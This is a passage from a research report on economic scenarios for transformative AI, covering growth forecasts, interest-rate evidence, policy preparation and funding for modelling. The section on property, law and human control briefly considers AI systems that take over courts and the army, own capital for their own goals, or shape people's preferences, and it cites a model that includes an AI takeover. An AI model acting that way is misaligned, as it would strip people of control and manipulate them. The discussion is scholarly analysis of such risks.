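| Adults working or looking for work (62.6% in 2025) | 59.1% | 55% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 75% | 80% |

The economists attributed about half of the fall in the workforce to AI, which amounts to roughly 10 million jobs.

Growth of 3.5 percent is remarkably low compared with the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. In their substantial scenario, growth reaches 5.4 percent by 2030 with AI doing an eighth of the country's work and no capable robots. Some of the gap comes from timing, since they give growth in a single, accelerating year and the survey question is about the longer run. Respondents were also told that adoption might lag behind ability, and the economists' comments mention power supply, ageing and the decades that earlier technologies took to spread. But for growth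 to stay at 3.5 percent until 2050, those obstacles would have to last for twenty years after machines can do nearly everything, and the models suggest they would have to be very strong.

The economists were unsure how fast the economy would grow under rapid progress, and their 80 percent range ran from 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues calculated that the experts' disagreement came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive.

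To see why, suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and another gives it 30 percent, and both think it would add 1 point to growth. Their overall forecasts differ by 0.2 points. Now suppose two others agree on a 14 percent chance, but one expects growth of 1 percent in that case and the other 7 percent. Their forecasts differ by 0.84 points. The finding therefore depends partly on most respondents expecting rapid progress to have a small effect. If they all expected it to bring 30 percent growth, their disagreement about how likely it is would matter much more.

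People who take explosive growth seriously also disagree about when it might come. Ege Erdil helped build *GATE*, the Epoch AI model in which investment, computing power and automation feed one another. Yet in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, more than a decade away. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent.

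### What interest rates reveal

*Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, uses bond prices to test whether investors expect transformative AI soon. It develops an argument the three first published in January 2023. Unlike survey answers, bond prices reflect beliefs that investors back with money. If investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be high, whether they expected AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

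People save to have more later. Somebody who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to go without today, and neither has somebody who expects to be dead. Both would save less or borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer a higher rate to attract money. In the standard growth model,

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth in consumption + yearly chance of extinction

where θ is the same measure of risk aversion as in the models of catastrophic risk. With impatience of 1 percent, θ equal to 1, growth of 1.5 percent and no danger of extinction, the rate is 2.5 percent. If people expected growth of 30 percent, it would be 31 percent. A 2 percent yearly chance of extinction adds 2 points.

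Share prices are a poorer test than interest rates because the effects on them conflict. Faster growth raises future profits, but a higher interest rate makes those profits worth less today, and extinction wipes them out. Interest rates rise whether people expect faster growth or extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found, in data from many countries, that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

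In early 2023, 30-year US inflation-protected bonds yielded roughly 1.5 percent a year above inflation. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish concluded that markets either were not expecting transformative AI within the next few decades or were badly wrong.

The test is much better at ruling out that investors confidently expect transformative AI than at ruling out that they see a modest chance of it. At worst, a bond's payment in 30 years is worth nothing to its owner, who may be dead or so rich that the money makes no difference. A 20 percent chance of such an outcome therefore lowers the bond's price by at most 20 percent, which raises its annual interest rate by only 0.7 percentage points. The table gives the largest possible increase for other cases.

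| Chance of transformation or extinction before the bond matures | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

By mid-2025, inflation-protected 10-year bonds paid about 2 percent. Investors would have demanded a much higher rate if they had thought AI had an even chance of transforming the economy within ten years, so they plainly didn't think that. But nobody could tell from bond rates whether investors saw a 10 percent chance within 30 years. The 30-year rate had risen by about one percentage point since early 2023, to around 2.5 percent. If AI were the whole reason, the rise would imply at least a 26 percent chance of transformation. Government borrowing and central banks' sales of bonds are more ordinary explanations, and a rush to finance data centres would raise rates even if nobody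 expected a transformation.

The same equation shows a weakness in the extreme scenario, which is consistent only if savers do not foresee the boom. If they expected consumption to grow by even 10 percent a year, safe loans would have to pay more than 10 percent. Yet the scenario's net return on capital, which is normally well above the safe rate, reaches only 8.3 percent.

Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a case in which expecting AI makes people save more. AI takes over work, and the income from that work goes to households in proportion to the wealth they hold when AI arrives, so people who foresee this compete to own as much as possible beforehand.

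In Maresca's model, all this saving lowers the rent that capital earns, because people accept a poor return today in exchange for a bigger claim on the AI economy. But the interest rate on one-year loans rises to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition for wealth. Households that are cutting back hard to buy capital will lend their money elsewhere only at a very high rate. The test therefore has to use loan rates instead of the return on capital, and a high savings rate isn't evidence that people don't expect transformative AI. If Maresca's mechanism is realistic, low interest rates are stronger evidence of what investors believe than the original argument suggests.

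Investors may be wrong. The superforecasters and AI researchers in Todd's comparison underestimated how fast AI would progress, and bond traders have no obvious advantage over them. Better-informed traders normally correct a wrong price by betting against it, but someone who bets against long-term bonds profits only if other investors change their minds while money still matters. If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect, and if it makes everyone rich, the winnings hardly matter. The bet may also lose money for years first, which is longer than most fund managers can wait. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect a transformation soon, but weaker evidence that it isn't coming.

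### Property, law and human control

An economic model can pass all these checks and still leave out what matters most. Kulveit argues that economists who write about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI) change a few parameters and keep the rest of society as it is. He describes economic reasoning as reducing an enormously complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually correct. The hard part is deciding what to keep, and economists made those decisions for an economy run by people.

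Property is his clearest example. In most models, whoever owns a data centre receives its income forever. In practice, ownership is often a row in a database kept by a state or a company, and it has value because a government is able and willing to enforce it. A model in which people own all the AI and live on the returns therefore includes an unstated forecast about who will hold power, which would have to be justified if AI systems run the police, the courts and the army.

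Other standard economic concepts may also stop applying. Economists take people's preferences as given, but a much more capable AI might shape ours as easily as parents shape a five-year-old's. Counting competing firms may be harder when AI systems can copy themselves or merge. Economists also distinguish labour, which nobody can own, from capital, which does nothing by itself. An AI that learns and makes decisions but belongs to a company has features of both, as slaves did in slave economies. If AI systems came to own capital and spend the income on their own goals, GDP might grow without benefiting people.

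Kulveit gives the example of an analysis that depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, where an error in any one could reverse the result. All ten would hold in only 0.6 percent of cases. This exaggerates the problem, because the assumptions aren't independent. Stable property, working courts and human control of the army would probably survive or fail together. If all ten assumptions held or failed together, the analysis would hold 60 percent of the time.

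Kulveit accepts that a narrow model can be useful if its authors mark where it stops applying. Korinek and colleagues meet that standard fairly well, since they stop in 2030 and list what they leave out. Assuming that American property law will survive until 2030 is also much safer than assuming it will survive AGI. Kulveit's objection applies more strongly to models that run for decades past full automation, and to summaries and posts that spread a model's results without its conditions.

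Some economists agree with him. Jakub Growiec, whose work replaces labour and capital with "hardware" and "software", commented under the essay that "reviewers hate unfamiliar setups" and that publishing papers on transformative AI is a nightmare. Small changes to familiar models are much easier to publish. Growiec's model with Klaus Prettner includes an AI takeover, which shows that economists can model the loss of human control. In a comment under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a related critique, he adds that his colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool in people's hands.

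Another reader objected to Kulveit's conclusion that people may need so much legal protection from AI influence that liberal assumptions no longer hold. Many free societies already restrict addictive drugs and other things that hijack people's preferences, and they remain broadly liberal. New protections might also be compatible with ordinary markets.

### Studying the wrong kind of AI

In September 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham, who commented on a draft of the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, argued that economists who set out to discuss transformative AI often end up analysing the AI that exists today. Even an excellent study of how chatbots help call-centre staff contains little information about an economy that doesn't need such staff.

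Cunningham later applied this criticism to himself, admitting in *Taking AGI Literally* (2026) that after two years of work on the economics of AI he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks that this might happen and that, if it did, "things would go bananas".

The best reply to these criticisms is that some economists do take AGI literally. In *We Won't Be Missed*, a chapter for the NBER volume on transformative AI, Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which the economy could grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all of the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do what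 a person does, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo therefore answers Cunningham's criticism but only partly answers Kulveit's. Once nearly all income comes from computing power, people's incomes depend on whether they own it, and the model doesn't explain why they still would.

Starting from today's AI is also reasonable for questions about the next few years. Acemoglu's low estimate covers ten years and is based on the evidence available when he made it. It is misleading only if readers apply it to AI that can do far more.

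Karger and colleagues offer their survey as evidence against another of Cunningham's views, that economists and AI researchers disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Their respondents disagreed more about AI's effects than about its pace. But the same answers lend some support to his complaint that economists picture the wrong AI. Economists who read about machines that surpass people at most mental and physical tasks and still predicted 3.5 percent growth may have thought hard about bottlenecks, or they may have pictured a better chatbot. The survey doesn't show which, but asking them which tasks would still need people in 2050, and why, would help.

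### The precedent of climate models

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. They use integrated assessment models, the same type of model as *GATE*, to calculate the harm done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), Robert Pindyck concluded that we learn "very little" from these models.

Pindyck mainly criticised the damage function, the equation that converts a temperature into a loss of GDP. Nobody has observed a modern economy at four or five degrees of warming, so modellers picked a convenient curve and chose its numbers to give plausible results. They also chose the discount rate, which had an enormous effect on the answer. The models almost entirely left out catastrophe, which Pindyck considered the main reason to act. He accepted guessing, but objected that the equations made guesses look like knowledge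 and that governments then used the results to set policy.

Several AI models rely on a weakly supported assumption, much like the damage function in climate economics. Examples are Jones's curve for how much risk a dollar removes and Sytsma's thousandfold range for the number of AI agents that a unit of hardware can run. AI modellers are in some ways worse off than climate economists, who can rely on physics for the link from carbon dioxide to temperature. Nobody has a comparable theory of how computing power turns into the ability to do a nurse's or a lawyer's job.

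Pindyck's criticism applies fully to the claim that a country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on AI safety, because the figure comes from a guess and policymakers might act on it. It applies less to the three scenarios, which have no probabilities attached and are published with results for different values of the unmeasured inputs. Their decimals are still misleading. In the substantial scenario, the average wage is 2.1 percent above the no-AI path, but it falls below that path with another reasonable value for the supply of capital.

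Pindyck suggested dropping the elaborate models and asking experts directly how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would cost. For AI, that would mean relying on experts whose median forecast for a machine solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. A model also relies on guesses, but economists write each one down, so they can see which to replace when AI's share of work or the return on capital turns out differently. The first useful test of the AI scenarios will also come soon, with the economic data for 2027, whereas a climate modeller's assumption about four degrees of warming may go untested for the rest of the century.

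## Why study a scenario that is not the most likely

Suppose economists are 90 percent sure that AI will add a little to growth over the next few years and put few people out of work. If they are right, a government would have almost nothing to decide, and a more exact growth estimate wouldn't change what it does. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, millions of office workers lose their jobs within two or three years, and a great deal depends on what the government has prepared. A funder who wants better decisions may get more from studying the second scenario, even though it probably won't happen.

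AI has so far had little visible effect on the American labour market as a whole. Korinek and colleagues point out that this is consistent both with effects that stay small and with a much larger change that has only just begun. Existing institutions could cope with small effects after minor adjustments, but a much larger change might require new ways of getting income to people whose work has lost its value.

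### What a warning is worth

The value of information is how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by doing a study before deciding. For example, suppose a severe scenario has a 10 percent chance of happening. Preparing for it costs $15 billion and saves $100 billion if it happens, and nothing otherwise. On average, preparing saves 0.10 × $100 billion = $10 billion, which is less than the cost, so the government doesn't prepare.

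Now a team of researchers offers to look for early signs. If the severe scenario is on its way, they have a 60 percent chance of raising the alarm. If it isn't, they have a 10 percent chance of raising a false one. Imagine 1,000 countries in this position. The scenario is coming in 100 of them, and the researchers raise the alarm in 60. In the other 900, they raise it in 90. That makes 150 alarms, of which 60 are right, so an alarm lifts the chance of the severe scenario from 10 to 40 percent. Preparing is then worthwhile, and the study is worth

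0.15 × (0.4 × 100 − 15) = 3.75

where 0.15 is the chance of an alarm. The government should be willing to pay up to 3.75 for the study, although most alarms are false and the researchers miss 40 percent of the severe cases.

The same study is worthless if no result could change the government's decision. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of the severe scenario is above 15 percent. If the chance starts at 2 percent, an alarm raises it only to 11 percent, and the government still does nothing. If it starts at 30 percent, the absence of an alarm lowers it only to 16 percent, and the government still prepares. The study has value only if the initial chance is between about 3 and 28 percent.

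| Chance of the severe scenario beforehand | Decision without the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Don't prepare | 0 |
| 5% | Don't prepare | 1.1 |
| 10% | Don't prepare | 3.75 |
| 15% | Toss-up | 6.4 |
| 20% | Prepare | 4.0 |
| 25% | Prepare | 1.6 |
| 30% | Prepare | 0 |

The study is most valuable if the severe scenario has a 15 percent chance of happening, because that is where the decision whether to prepare is closest. If the chance were 50 percent, the study would be a waste of money, because nobody would need persuading to prepare.

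### Learning what would work

The researchers in this example can tell, to some extent, which future is coming, but scenario models mostly can't show that. Korinek and colleagues could run their extreme scenario a thousand times without learning anything about how likely it is, because they chose its inputs. Evidence about its likelihood comes from payroll records, surveys of firms and tests of AI systems. A scenario model can help people work out which policies would be useful if the scenario happened.

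That can also be worth paying for, as a second invented example shows. The severe scenario now has a 20 percent chance, and the government has two possible policies, each costing 15. In that scenario, one policy would save 100 and the other nothing, but the government can't tell which is which. Picking one at random saves 0.20 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 on average and costs 15. Adopting both saves 20 on average and costs 30, so the government does nothing. If a study shows which policy works, the government can adopt that one alone, saving 20 on average for 15. The study is worth 5, even though it doesn't change the chance of the severe scenario.

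The study has to be quite reliable, though. The average saving is 20 multiplied by the share of the time the study identifies the right policy, so the study has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to be worth anything. If the severe scenario has less than a 15 percent chance, even knowing for certain which policy works is worthless by itself, because the right policy would cost more than it saves on average.

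The case for modelling an unlikely scenario is much stronger when someone is also collecting the data that would reveal its approach. Suppose the scenario has a 10 percent chance, there are two policies to choose from, and the researchers from the first example are looking for early signs. Their alarm alone is worth 1.5, because after an alarm the government has to pay for both policies. Knowing which policy works is worth nothing alone, but combined with the alarm the total value is 3.75.

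*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) is an example of using a scenario to learn which policies would work. Its model divides the world into 17 regions. In the main scenario, automation makes labour's share of American income fall ten times as fast as it otherwise would. Benzell and Ye then add a basic income of $5,000 a year. If a progressive income tax or a value-added tax pays for it, the lowest-earning 76 percent of Americans are considerably better off, and GDP in 2050 is only 2 to 3 percent lower. If a corporate tax pays for it and other countries don't raise theirs, businesses move abroad, tax revenue falls and every group is worse off.

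A government could use this finding without thinking the scenario likely. The finding depends on how easily companies can move, and parts of the model are hard to believe. In the model, for example, China doesn't adopt the most advanced technology until 2046 because its labour is cheap and borrowing is expensive, yet Chinese companies already build and use advanced AI. But the warning about taxes also has support outside this model. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, expect a higher tax on capital to raise less money and do more damage if countries don't coordinate.

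### Preparing before the evidence is in

Both examples assume that the government has time to prepare after it learns something, which may not be true in practice. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a government that waits for clear evidence may not have it until early 2029, when agencies publish the data for 2028. If a new benefit then takes three years to legislate and set up, it will be ready in 2032, two years after unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario.

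Dynan and colleagues see the same danger in waiting. Waiting lets policymakers target whatever problem appears, but when Chinese imports destroyed American factory jobs, much of the policy discussion came only after the damage had become entrenched. Waiting can also rule out some policies. If the gains from AI go mostly to a few owners of capital, those owners may become powerful enough to block policies that would share the gains.

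Their own study uses four scenarios covering the next 30 years, to which they don't attach probabilities.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in the number of workers | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rising tide | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth |
| Jobs lost while new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth |
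| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

Even the mildest scenario involves a decision about public spending. Its faster growth lowers federal debt after 30 years by 39 percent of GDP, about half of the rise in official projections. But 30 of those 39 points depend on the projections' assumption that public spending will lag behind the economy, which American politicians have not usually allowed for long. A government that counted on the whole windfall would probably be disappointed. Research on a comfortable scenario can therefore still be worth funding.

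Some measures help in several scenarios. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting a small, modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. They also suggest that the government perhaps buy a modest amount of shares. Governments can expand an existing programme faster than they can create one. Helping laid-off workers also has some value whatever happens with AI, since people will keep losing jobs to trade and other technologies.

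That ordinary value can make preparing worthwhile at a much lower chance of the severe scenario. Suppose that, in the first example, preparing also saves 8 if the severe scenario doesn't come. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of the severe scenario is above about 8 percent, instead of 15. At 10 percent, the government should prepare without waiting for an alarm. However, it would need to study more than one scenario to find out that the measure helps in both.

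A government can also decide in advance what would trigger a policy. Dynan and colleagues give the examples of aid for laid-off workers that starts if unemployment stays above a set level, and stock purchases that start if capital's share of income passes a threshold. Choosing the right statistic is difficult. According to *Brief #14* from Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on AI's economic effects, Anthropic's policy framework has three tiers, for unemployment of around 5 percent, around 10 percent and above any historical peak. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, unemployment in 2030 is only 4.6 percent despite the lost office jobs, so a policy triggered by recession-level unemployment would not start. Windfall Trust suggests watching hiring and the share of people in the labour force instead, because many of those affected would stop looking for work or never start looking.

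Another reason to study a scenario is that few others have, since we tend to learn more from the first serious study of a question than from the tenth. In 2024, Benzell and Ye described their research agenda as "currently unfunded". That argument is weaker now, because in 2026 alone governments, central banks and AI companies have all published work on AI scenarios. For example, *Economic Policy for AGI*, from the DeepMind Institute, judges eleven policies partly by how well they would work in different scenarios (Jacobs and Imas, 2026). Neglect is still a good reason to study what this work leaves out, such as the effects on poorer countries, but not to pay for another general set of American scenarios.

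### Planning backwards from 2030

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The paper describes four possible states of AI in 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, but unreliably | Detailed instructions and checking |
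| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Clear tasks and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take a month | General goals and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, and complex physical work in many industries | Collaboration where necessary |

Hobbs and colleagues described four scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. They interviewed nine specialists in AI and robotics, whose expectations matched the middle two. Hobbs and colleagues kept the other two because the specialists had little confidence in their predictions and all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

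AI has already passed the paper's first scenario, in which progress stops at roughly the level of October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends. The best FrontierMath score the paper gives for 2025 is 20 percent, and AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026. AI could still stop improving tomorrow, but at a much higher level. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, also from 2026, has five scenarios and lists continued improvement among its key findings.

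The OECD scenarios cover what AI can do, without saying much about jobs or incomes. The Windfall Trust and Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with unions and other groups, drew on them for a workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes the two futures that the organisers prepared:

- In "Slow", AI improves at a decreasing rate and stays mostly in office work. More people have too few hours, short contracts and unstable incomes, but headline unemployment stays too low to prompt a response.
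- In "Fast", AI improves more quickly than it does now, and so do robots. Jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the gains go to owners of assets before tax and welfare systems can adapt.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how 46 participants worked backwards from 2030 to find actions worth starting in 2026 whichever future came. About a third came from industry, including the leading AI companies, and most of the rest came from unions and civil society groups. Small groups revised a starter list of proposals, then everyone voted for the most promising.

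In the discussions about the United States, support was stronger for taxing the wealth that AI creates, extending collective bargaining, making unemployment insurance more generous, and expanding training at community colleges and in apprenticeships. Participants also favoured building on Medicare and Social Security to offer services that don't depend on having a job, because in the Fast future a government might not have time to create new programmes. Participants in the global discussions favoured open AI models trained on local data, worker protections in public purchasing, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and better data on AI's effects.

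Votes can show which proposals have support, but they can't show whether those proposals would work, and a different guest list might well have produced a different ranking. The disagreements are in some ways more informative. American participants mostly wanted training in both futures, while participants in the global discussions tended to see it as useful mainly in the Slow one. Economists could model how useful training would be in the Fast future. Some groups wanted automatic triggers, and others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis. Many participants also felt that their proposals might be too small for the Fast future.

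Two futures may also be too few, because a policy can pass or fail in both and still have a quite different effect in a scenario between them. Neither Slow nor Fast matches the OECD scenario in which progress continues, one of the two that the specialists expected. In particular, neither covers AI that takes over a lot of office work while robots lag behind, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Retraining office workers as electricians could help a great deal in that scenario, whereas in Fast, robots might soon do electrical work too.

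Other organisations have used games instead of workshops. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) reports on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than existing safety nets could handle. These warnings aren't evidence that mass displacement is more likely, since the organisers had built the crisis into the game, but players can find gaps in a government's plans.

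### The precedent of bank stress tests

Bank supervisors have long studied events they don't expect. In a stress test, they describe a deep recession, estimate how much each bank would lose and check whether it would have enough capital left. A bank that falls short may have to raise more. The recession is supposed to be severe but plausible. If it were so mild that every bank survived, or so extreme that none did, the test wouldn't help supervisors decide which banks need more capital.

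In January 2026, a committee of British MPs asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specifically for AI. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the MPs also criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach. In a letter to the committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejects that description but agrees that stress tests and scenarios are valuable, particularly because the future of AI is so uncertain. The Bank is working out a range of AI scenarios so that its existing tests cover them, but she doesn't promise a separate AI test.

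A group that the Bank co-chairs has already published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools, so that financial firms can test their defences. The Bank is also working with other countries on simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets, to see when they might all sell at once and make a crash worse.

The Bank also worries about a sharp fall in the prices of AI-related assets, especially as companies borrow more to build data centres. Prices could fall because AI disappoints investors, so a severe scenario doesn't have to involve very capable AI. A funder interested only in explosive growth would miss this scenario.

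Bank stress tests are a precedent for studying unlikely cases, but they have two advantages that economic scenarios for AI lack. Supervisors can base their hypothetical recessions on many past ones, while nobody has seen an economy lose a fifth of its office jobs in under four years. Supervisors can also order a bank to act on the result. There may be nobody with both the power and the intention to use a model of mass unemployment, in which case its value of information is zero.

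### Objections to funding unlikely scenarios

Even if modellers won't give probabilities, a rough range is often enough for a funder to choose between studying mass unemployment and studying any other disaster that someone can describe. In the first example, the study is worth something at any chance between about 3 and 28 percent, so people who disagree a lot about the probability can still agree to pay for it. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average chance of 14 percent. Rapid progress is not the same as a severe economic outcome, but the estimate suggests that such an outcome is at least worth considering.

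This reply works for modellers, who can leave out probabilities and let readers supply their own, but it doesn't justify a funder in ignoring probability altogether. Paying for one study instead of another already implies that its scenario is likely enough to matter, and it is better to write that judgement down.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* makes a related case for the more moderate scenario. It discusses estimates that AI investment could raise GDP by 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030, and calls 5 points the most relevant for decisions because the higher figures depend on speculative productivity booms. But a speculative scenario can still be relevant to decisions, and an extra 58 points would plainly require more decisions than an extra 5. If the assumptions are so speculative that a model can't reliably distinguish good policies from bad ones, however, studying the scenario may be worth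 nothing, as in the second example.

Another objection is that people mistake vivid scenarios for forecasts, and they do. The Chinese business site Huxiu covered Korinek and colleagues' work in *当AI让GDP暴涨32%，劳动者却可能更穷* ("When AI sends GDP soaring 32 percent, workers may be poorer", 2026). A second headline, for sharing online, presents the extreme scenario's 45 percent labour share as a warning from Anthropic and Bill Gates. The article does explain that the scenarios are not a forecast. It also reports that total labour income in the extreme scenario is 0.5 percent higher than without AI, which fits poorly with its title.

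Mistakes like this can do more harm than a study does good. In the first example, the study is worth 3.75 to a government that prepares only after an alarm. If publicity about the severe scenario made the government prepare regardless of what the researchers found, it would pay 15 to save an average of 10, a net loss of 5. Information can't hurt a perfectly rational decision-maker, but governments and newspaper readers aren't perfectly rational. Disclaimers evidently don't solve the problem. Publishing a dull scenario alongside the dramatic one and naming the evidence that would distinguish them probably both help.

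A vivid scenario can also draw useful criticism. The AI Futures Project published one in which the United States and China limit computing power through tradable permits and the economy grows by 50 percent in 2032. According to Windfall Trust, critics attacked specific assumptions, such as how fast AI would spread and how much it would speed up its own development. In a model by Tom Cunningham and others, the current returns to using AI in AI research are below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though they are rising. People can measure and argue about assumptions like these well before 2032.

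Studying the future may also take attention from people AI is harming now. Partnership on AI reports that American employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. Some of these employers may be using AI as an excuse after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The total is also small compared with the well over a million Americans whom employers lay off in an ordinary month. But someone who lost a job in 2026 may reasonably ask why economists are studying what could happen in 2030.

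Studying a less likely scenario can still help people who lose their jobs this year when the same policies would help in both cases. Better unemployment insurance and retraining would help them now, and studying how these systems would cope with five times as many claims may reveal faults that already exist. Research on how to tax an economy without human workers, for example, would help them much less. Few economists can build these models, so the funder has to decide whether their time is better spent on that question or on today's layoffs.

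Finally, Pascal's mugging can apply to research, because huge stakes might seem to justify studying any scenario, however improbable. The value-of-information formula doesn't prevent this. If the severe scenario in the first example caused a loss of a million instead of 100, the study would be worth doing even if the scenario had a 1 in 400,000 chance of happening.

But the formula assumes that the researchers are six times as likely to raise the alarm when the scenario is coming as when it isn't. At odds of 1 in 400,000, only about one alarm in 67,000 would be right, and such events are too rare for anyone to have checked the researchers' record. If their alarms are no more likely when the scenario is coming, the study is worthless however high the stakes. A funder can therefore reject such proposals if they offer no evidence that the study can tell whether the scenario is coming. The problem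 is less serious for the economic scenarios, because few economists think they are anywhere near that unlikely.

The blogger strangecosmos, who thinks dangerous artificial general intelligence is very unlikely within a decade, objects to how people use precaution to justify particular projects. In *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, strangecosmos imagines asking for $100,000 to study how the *Tao Te Ching*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, could make AI safer, and argues that "just in case" can't be enough to justify a grant because it would support this one as well as any other. strangecosmos accepts spending up to a few million dollars to investigate whether the danger is real, much as astronomers look for asteroids, and more if the evidence grows.

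That demand is fair, and it applies to economic models too. The post also argues for delay on the grounds that people in the 1890s, who didn't know how nuclear bombs would work, could have done almost nothing to prevent accidents with them. This argument is weaker against economic research, because a government can find out whether its unemployment offices could process five million extra claims without knowing how a future AI system works.

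## Who pays for the work and how grants are judged

The two largest pledges of 2026 for research and projects on AI's economic effects come from organisations with a stake in how AI develops. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, promised $250 million, and Anthropic promised $200 million. Neither has said how much of this will go to economic models.

### What the money buys

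In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation's May 2026 announcement, Siddarth and Zaremba say the foundation will fund better measurement of AI's effects, help for workers during the disruption, and designs for new institutions that could share the gains if less income came from wages. They argue for preparing before the evidence is conclusive, writing that "we cannot afford to waste time waiting for certainty". They are particularly interested in combining scenario planning with simulations in which many AI programs act out an economy.

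They expected to announce the first initiatives before the end of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced more than $125 million for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Both awards come from other programmes, and none of the headlines in the foundation's latest news mentions economic modelling. Modelling is cheap by comparison, since 1 percent of the $250 million would pay for six teams at $400,000 each.

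Anthropic mostly wants to pay for experiments. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, for large trials of policies such as guaranteed jobs or longer-lasting income support. One suggestion is a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands its best retraining programmes to see whether they still work for far more people. Such a trial could improve economic models, even if the fund doesn't pay for modelling, by measuring how quickly office workers move into other occupations, which Korinek and colleagues had to guess for their extreme scenario.

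The fund won't directly support anything below $1 million, which rules out most modelling projects, since they need little more than a few salaries. A year earlier, Anthropic was offering awards of $10,000 to $50,000 for empirical research, but it found many small grants hard to manage. Anthropic also plans to commit 5 percent of its shares to another fund, if stockholders approve, and gives AI's effects on workers as one possible use (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). For every $100 billion that Anthropic is worth, those shares would be worth $5 billion, or 25 times the research fund.

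In June 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, offered a total of $10 million to $30 million for work on health and wellbeing in a world transformed by AI, particularly in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* lists grants from under $100,000 to over $1 million. The programme is for questions such as how a poorer country could adapt if AI disrupted its labour market, and does not cover building new AI tools.

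The same funder, Open Philanthropy, had already supported Epoch AI, the group behind *GATE*. It recommended $188,558 for Epoch's "worldview investigations" related to AI, and $1.96 million and $6.92 million for general support, which Epoch could spend as it saw fit. General support suits modelling because modellers often learn only halfway through which assumption matters most.

Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, pays early-career researchers up to $200,000 for field and natural experiments on AI in the workplace. Its 2026 priorities are worker displacement and AI's effect on scientific productivity. The Sloan Foundation, which helped pay for the 2025 Stanford conference on transformative AI, funds a broader range of research on the US economy, from childcare to new technologies.

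OpenAI also gives grants separately from the foundation. In August 2026 it chose 14 projects from more than 400 applicants. The grants total $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). That averages about $71,000 in cash per project. One grant goes to a commission, led by two Washington think tanks, that will describe low, moderate and high disruption and link warning signs in the data to policies. Another pays for the Windfall Trust's working groups on economic policy under different AI scenarios.

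OpenAI (2026) set up an Economic Research Exchange for studies that need the company's own data. Each project gets $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, so a year-long study would receive $115,000. Each project also gets access to approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement, which economists may value more than the money.

### One proposal under two sets of rules

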